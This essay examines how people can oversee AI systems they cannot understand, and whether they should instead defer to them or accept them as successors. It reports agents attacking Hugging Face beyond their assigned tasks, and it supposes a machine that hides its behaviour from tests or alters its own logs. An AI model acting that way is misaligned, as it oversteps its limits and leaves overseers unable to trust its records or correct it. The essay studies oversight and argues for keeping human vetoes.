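A hospital manager can't follow a surgeon's judgement in the middle of an operation, but she can count the results. Suppose that 2 per cent of patients normally die after a certain operation, and a surgeon loses eight of his first 100. A surgeon of normal skill would do that badly by chance only about one time in a thousand, so the manager has good reason to investigate, although she couldn't perform the operation herself. Similarly, scientists still have no complete account of how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but doctors have used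 them since the 1840s and know the doses, the side effects and the signs of trouble.

When harm is discovered too late to prevent, records can help stop it from happening again. Airliners carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash and regulators can change the rules for other aircraft. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has called on companies to do something similar by systematically logging incidents of misbehaviour and investigating the most serious in depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined records of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. It found agents reasoning in readable words that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so the records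 do not suggest that incomprehensible thinking was to blame. However, some passages were unclear, and there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI.

Overseers also limit what a person or system may do. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and a bank trader needs a second signature to risk more than a set amount. Such limits work whether or not the manager understands the trader's strategy.

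The remaining tool for overseers is the power to stop a system, even one they do not understand. Nobody fully understands why share prices move as they do, but American exchanges normally suspend trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, without first having to explain the fall.

A defender of the first premise can answer that somebody understands most of these systems. The passenger doesn't know how the aircraft works, but its engineers do, and other surgeons can review a surgeon's decisions. No such experts would exist for a machine whose concepts exceeded everyone's. This answer is a good one for surgeons and aircraft, but it is weaker for anaesthetics and much weaker for markets, which combine the plans of millions of people, each of whom knows only a small part of the whole.

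A more defensible premise is that overseers must be able to notice unacceptable behaviour in time to respond effectively. People might be able to do this even if they could not follow a machine's reasoning. It would depend on how fast the machine acts, whether it can hide what it does, and whether people can undo the damage.

### Speed, concealment and irreversible acts

Wiener had already warned that people may understand a fast machine too late to stop it. One way to deal with this, used in financial markets, is to write a rule in advance and have a machine apply it. On 6 May 2010, a wave of largely automated selling drove American share prices down too quickly for people to meet and agree on a response. The fall in the main futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon recovered. This works only for dangers that people can describe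 beforehand in terms a simple program can measure, such as a falling price.

Shutting down such a system also has to be safe. Turning off an autopilot doesn't help a passenger who distrusts it if no one on board can fly. Similarly, a city that had handed its power grid to a machine couldn't safely turn the machine off if it no longer employed engineers who could run the grid.

A system that conceals its behaviour can make both its results and its records misleading. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators had drawn the wrong conclusion from real measurements because the cars ran differently under test. Researchers uncovered the problem by fitting instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.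 They didn't need to understand the software, but they did need a measurement it was not designed to detect. A machine much better than people at anticipating measurements would leave fewer that could expose it. If it could also alter its own logs, the logs would be unreliable, and people would have to keep records somewhere it could not reach.

Irreversible acts are the hardest to oversee. The hospital manager learned about the surgeon from eight deaths, and no one would accept that method for an action that might kill millions. A record of success gives little reassurance, because a machine that has passed all 100 of its independent trials could still have a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Overseers therefore have to judge irreversible acts in advance, and interactive proofs or debate may help with some of them.

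They also have to recognise which acts are irreversible, and unfamiliar concepts do threaten this part of oversight directly. A list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. Someone from the 11th century might forbid a machine to poison the well or burn the crops, but not to release a refrigerant gas that slowly destroys the ozone layer. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything that people don't recognise stays off it until they have studied it. Such a list would stop the machine from releasing the gas, but it would also stop it from installing the air conditioner until someone had learned enough physics to approve it.

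## The argument that people should defer to such systems

Limiting a machine to a list of permitted actions can prevent it from releasing a dangerous gas, but can also prevent it from providing an air conditioner. Someone who minds that loss may conclude that people should stop requiring their own approval and accept the machine's judgement. That conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that people cannot oversee such machines. If people had no power to overrule a machine, telling them not to would be pointless. A machine could also be both impossible to oversee and very unreliable, which would be a reason not to build it.

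Deference can apply to beliefs or to actions. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. A weather forecaster is a theoretical authority, while an air traffic controller is a practical one, because a pilot has to turn when told to. Showing that a machine's beliefs are more accurate than ours establishes at most that it is a theoretical authority.

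### The case for deferring

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the principle of epistemic deference, which holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He offered it as a rule of thumb for choosing the machine's goals. Because people disagree about ethics and may all be mistaken, he wanted to leave part of that thinking to the machine. He did not rule out human review, and in the same chapter he asked whether people should approve a superintelligence's plans before it carries them out.

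A more general argument for deference goes like this:

1. On some kind of question, a system is right more often than the people who oversee it.
2. When they disagree, the system is therefore more likely to be right.
3. People who overrule it will replace a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.
4. So people who want good outcomes should not overrule it.

For questions with two possible answers, the second step follows from the first even if the system and its overseers tend to make the same mistakes. Shared successes and shared mistakes affect both scores equally, so the system's lead must come from cases where they disagree.

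The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory that could turn this advice into a duty. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers that authority is a service. According to Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz sets two main conditions. First, people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Second, the matter must be one on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.

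Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. If the board can judge better than the members what keeps the marina running well, its rule replaces the members' own reasons for and against the toys. Members shouldn't weigh those reasons again, because the board has already taken them into account.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers extending this idea to beliefs people get from AI systems. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, a reliable system's answer replaces the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view appeals to the system's track record. If the system reliably outperforms the user, mixing her judgement with its answer risks making the result less accurate.

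Whether an overseer does harm by mixing her own reasons with the system's answer depends on how well she weighs them. Suppose the system is right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and she is right 80 per cent of the time. With nothing else to go on, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the system's answer and 4 to 1 in favour of hers. If she weighs the two correctly, she will side with the system whenever they disagree, as preemptionism recommends. But if three equally good overseers all object, and everyone's errors are independent, their combined odds are 64 to 1 and the system is probably wrong. Someone who followed preemptionism and discarded the human reasons would miss this. Lange also rejects preemptionism, in favour of a "total evidence" view on which the system's answer is one strong reason among others.

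### When a veto helps

An overseer often has to decide whether to block a proposed action, and blocking a good action may do much more or less harm than allowing a bad one. Suppose the same system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are good and 50 are harmful. The overseer judges 800 of them correctly and blocks those she thinks are harmful.

If her errors are independent of the system's, she blocks 40 of the harmful actions and 190 of the good ones, so the system is right in about 83 per cent of the cases where she objects.

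More generally, let *k* be the number of harmful actions she blocks. She makes 200 mistakes altogether. She lets through 50 − k harmful actions, so her other 150 + k mistakes are good actions that she blocks. If letting through a harmful action costs H times as much as blocking a good one, her veto helps when

kH > 150 + k, or H > 1 + 150/k.

| Harmful actions blocked, out of 50 | Good actions blocked, out of 950 | The veto helps if H is more than |
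|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 4 |
| 40 (independent errors) | 190 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 160 | 16 |
| 0 (she shares all the system's errors) | 150 | No value is enough |

If allowing a harmful action is as bad as blocking a good one, the veto does harm in every row, and the argument for deference is right. But if the actions are prescriptions, a harmful one may kill the patient, while blocking a good one delays treatment by a day for a second check. If the first mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the second, the veto is worthwhile even if the overseer catches only one harmful prescription in 50. A system can therefore be more reliable than its overseer and still do better with her veto than without it.

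The example also assumes that she blocks everything she doubts. Her 80 per cent is an average, and she may do much better in the few cases where she has information the system lacks, such as an allergy missing from the patient's record. If she used her veto only in those cases, it might help even when the two mistakes are equally harmful.

In practice, people overseeing AI systems don't seem to be very good at judging when to defer to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. When people's first judgement conflicted with the AI's, they switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong.

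The AI disagreed and was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 per cent. Out of 100 cases, people correctly settled about 7 of the 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 10 of the 13 in which it was wrong, a total of 17 or 18. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have settled 21 correctly. These averages support deference, although on some of the tasks people with advice did better than the AI alone.

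Berger and colleagues recommend asking a person for a judgement before she sees the AI's answer, and bringing in a second person if she and the AI disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But the second person, who had not seen the AI's answers, disagreed with the wrong ones only 47 per cent of the time. People and machines evidently find many of the same cases hard, so human overseers catch fewer of the machine's errors than they would if the two erred independently.

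Showing people the machine's answer can make their errors coincide more with the machine's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in the output of other AI systems. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. They also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. However, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that dividing work by confidence may keep people from reviewing the AI's confident errors, where a veto would be most useful.

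### Whether anyone could know that the system is reliable

The veto example stipulates that the system is right 95 per cent of the time. In practice somebody has to establish this, and one of Raz's conditions for authority is that people can know whether the authority meets his other conditions. If they can't, they obey the right authority only by luck. Placani doubts that Raz's theory can satisfy this requirement. If a person shows that she would do better by following an authority, she has a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but this is not evidence that it is legitimate. The distinction may not matter to a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but it would matter to people who were told they had a duty to obey a machine.

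To measure a system's reliability, people have to compare its answers with the right ones. They can check a forecast of next year's rents after a year, but they can't check advice about the next century in time to decide whether to follow it. A system that makes good short-term forecasts may not make good long-term ones.

A system can also be accurate on average but unreliable on one kind of question. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and the system gets 9 of them wrong, while the other 100 are of a new kind and it gets 41 of them wrong. It is still right 95 per cent of the time. An overseer who is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds should defer on the routine questions and use her own judgement on the new ones, which would reduce the total from 50 mistakes to 29. To do this, she has to know which questions are new. The amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs exploited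 a kind of position that the programs treated as ordinary.

Accuracy is also not enough if the system doesn't share what it knows. Bostrom's principle is about a superintelligence's beliefs, but people would have access only to its statements. Lange discusses a definition under which an epistemic authority must be both able and willing to help the person who relies on it. A machine could understand the housing market perfectly and still give a city false advice because it was pursuing some other goal. People would need evidence of its honesty. A record of correct answers provides that evidence only if the machine had something to gain by lying when it gave them.

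The defender of deference can accept all this and make deference conditional. Lange would have people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, and withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

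The philosopher Travis Quigley takes a similar position on obeying the state. He argues that a habit of obedience that people can break when necessary is likely to produce better results than strict deference.

Lange adds that his rule would help experts keep their skills, since they would have to stay alert for exceptions. This matters because an overseer who had been right 80 per cent of the time might be far less accurate after ten years of agreeing with the machine. But the fourth exception is hard to apply to a machine with concepts that its overseers lack. A doctor can check whether a patient's record mentions an allergy, but if a machine describes the patient in terms no doctor understands, she may not be able to tell whether it has allowed for the allergy.

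Some philosophers reject the comparison with experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, and that their accuracy would not oblige people to rely on them. That may be right about the word "expertise", but a source need not be an expert to be worth relying on. A thermometer is not an expert, yet a nurse would be making a mistake if she ignored its reading and judged a patient's temperature by touch.

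### Whether being right makes one the boss

A machine's skill at establishing facts doesn't settle whose values should count. If it correctly forecasts that a tax exemption will lower rents by 5 per cent but force 300 tenants to move while builders replace their homes, the council still has to decide whether the lower rents justify the moves. Bostrom would answer that the machine could also work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But people would disagree about which of their wishes to correct and how to combine the results, and the machine would need some answer to both questions before it could start.

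Raz's second condition also limits deference to such systems. A system might pick a better husband for a woman than she would, but she could still reasonably think it more important to choose for herself. Voters may likewise think it more important to choose their own laws.

The American philosopher David Estlund takes the objection further. He asks what would follow if there really were better and worse political decisions, and some people were better at recognising them. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the reasoning that Estlund wants to resist:

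1. There are standards, independent of the procedure used, for judging public decisions.
2. Some people know better than others what meets those standards.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. So authority should be concentrated in the hands of the people who know best.

Estlund calls this rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". He can grant the first two steps and reject the third, because being right does not give someone authority over others. For example, a doctor who knows what her neighbour should eat has no right to control his meals. Power over people who haven't agreed to it needs a justification they could reasonably accept, and they could reasonably reject any particular list of the wise.

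Danaher applies the argument to rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software places each item wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit next to kitchenware. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He thinks public decisions could likewise move from systems that people can follow to ones they can't.

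One reply is that people don't need to understand every detail. Perhaps taxpayers only have to know that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders for audit. Danaher answers that this isn't enough when the state can coerce them, and that they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the algorithm uses, though not every line of the calculation.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because opaque rulers go on to violate people's rights and their own obligations to the public, and an algorithm doesn't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense. The paper suggests that standards designed for human rulers may therefore not fit algorithms. But this doesn't help the tax office, because the officials who use the algorithm do have obligations, and a taxpayer who can't learn why they are auditing him can't tell whether they have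 met those obligations.

Danaher takes the benefits of deferring seriously. Algorithms can find tax fraud that understaffed agencies miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He doubts that human review would preserve these benefits while removing the threat of rule by algorithm. If the systems are too complex, nobody can review them properly, and if only specialists can, specialists would rule the public instead. His doubts are reasonable, but a community already depends on specialists to inspect its bridges, and it can dismiss them. It keeps some control as long as it can also stop using the algorithm.

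People who value democracy only for its results have less reason to object to deferring to a machine that gets better results. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. If so, making sounder decisions would not by itself give a machine the authority of a vote.

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem described a practical difficulty with deferring to such systems. He imagined societies that had become too complicated for people to steer and had handed the task to a machine regulator. The regulator works as a "black box", a device that people can use without knowing how it gets from input to output. Lem didn't consider this absurd, since everyone already uses a brain in the same way. But he worried that under "electrocracy", as he called it, people would be unable to tell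 whether a hardship the regulator imposed was a necessary sacrifice or a mistake, even if the machine never rebelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority that people in fact obey from authority that is justified. People could obey Lem's regulator for centuries without knowing whether its authority was justified.

### Welcoming machines as successors

Some people would have machines take over because they see them as humanity's heirs, rather than because of the advice machines could give. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described future machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. They would inherit human culture and carry it farther, and for longer, than human bodies could. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and step aside once people had nothing more to contribute.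 He hoped that people could first arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves, as ageing parents do.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), holds a similar view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect that machines, or people enhanced by machines, will succeed humans: humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He regards this succession as a major transition in the history of the universe, from things that reproduce to things that are designed, and thinks people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

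Moravec and Sutton don't need the premise that machines know what is good for people. Their case rests on the value the machines would have in themselves and on their descent from human culture, so the objections about reliability don't apply to it, but others do. Succession could be inevitable without being good, and people who expect it can still try to influence when it happens and what the successors are like. Moravec and Sutton could agree with that, since parents try to influence their children too. The comparison with children is weaker on consent. A parent who makes way for a child gives up her own place, but people who handed the world to machines would also give up the places of everyone who objected. It also matters whether the machines would have experiences or care about anything that people value, because if they did neither, there might be nobody to be proud of.

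### What European law requires

European law has restricted decisions made by machines alone since 1995, when a data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

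- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed the high-risk rules. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

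Article 14 therefore requires more than the power to intervene, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the system's reasoning. A bank employee, for example, must know what a credit score of 0.7 means and which applicants the system tends to misjudge, but not how it combined the facts about a particular applicant. Another article of the Act comes closer to what Danaher wants by giving people a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of some decisions that significantly affect them.

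The Act leaves overseers free to defer. It requires that they be able to override the system but does not say when they should, so a bank could follow its system's recommendation in almost every case. Whether overseers can use this power in practice depends on how the bank treats them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that they must know they may override, practise on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. They must also be able to overrule it without damaging their careers, which is unlikely if their employer judges them by how many cases they process. The same work also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

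A machine with concepts beyond human reach might still satisfy Article 14. If it marked a loan as likely to default, and tests showed where its forecasts were reliable, an employee could interpret the forecast, monitor the results and override the forecast without understanding the concepts behind it. The article would be much harder to satisfy if the forecast itself used a concept no one could learn, because no one could interpret it correctly.
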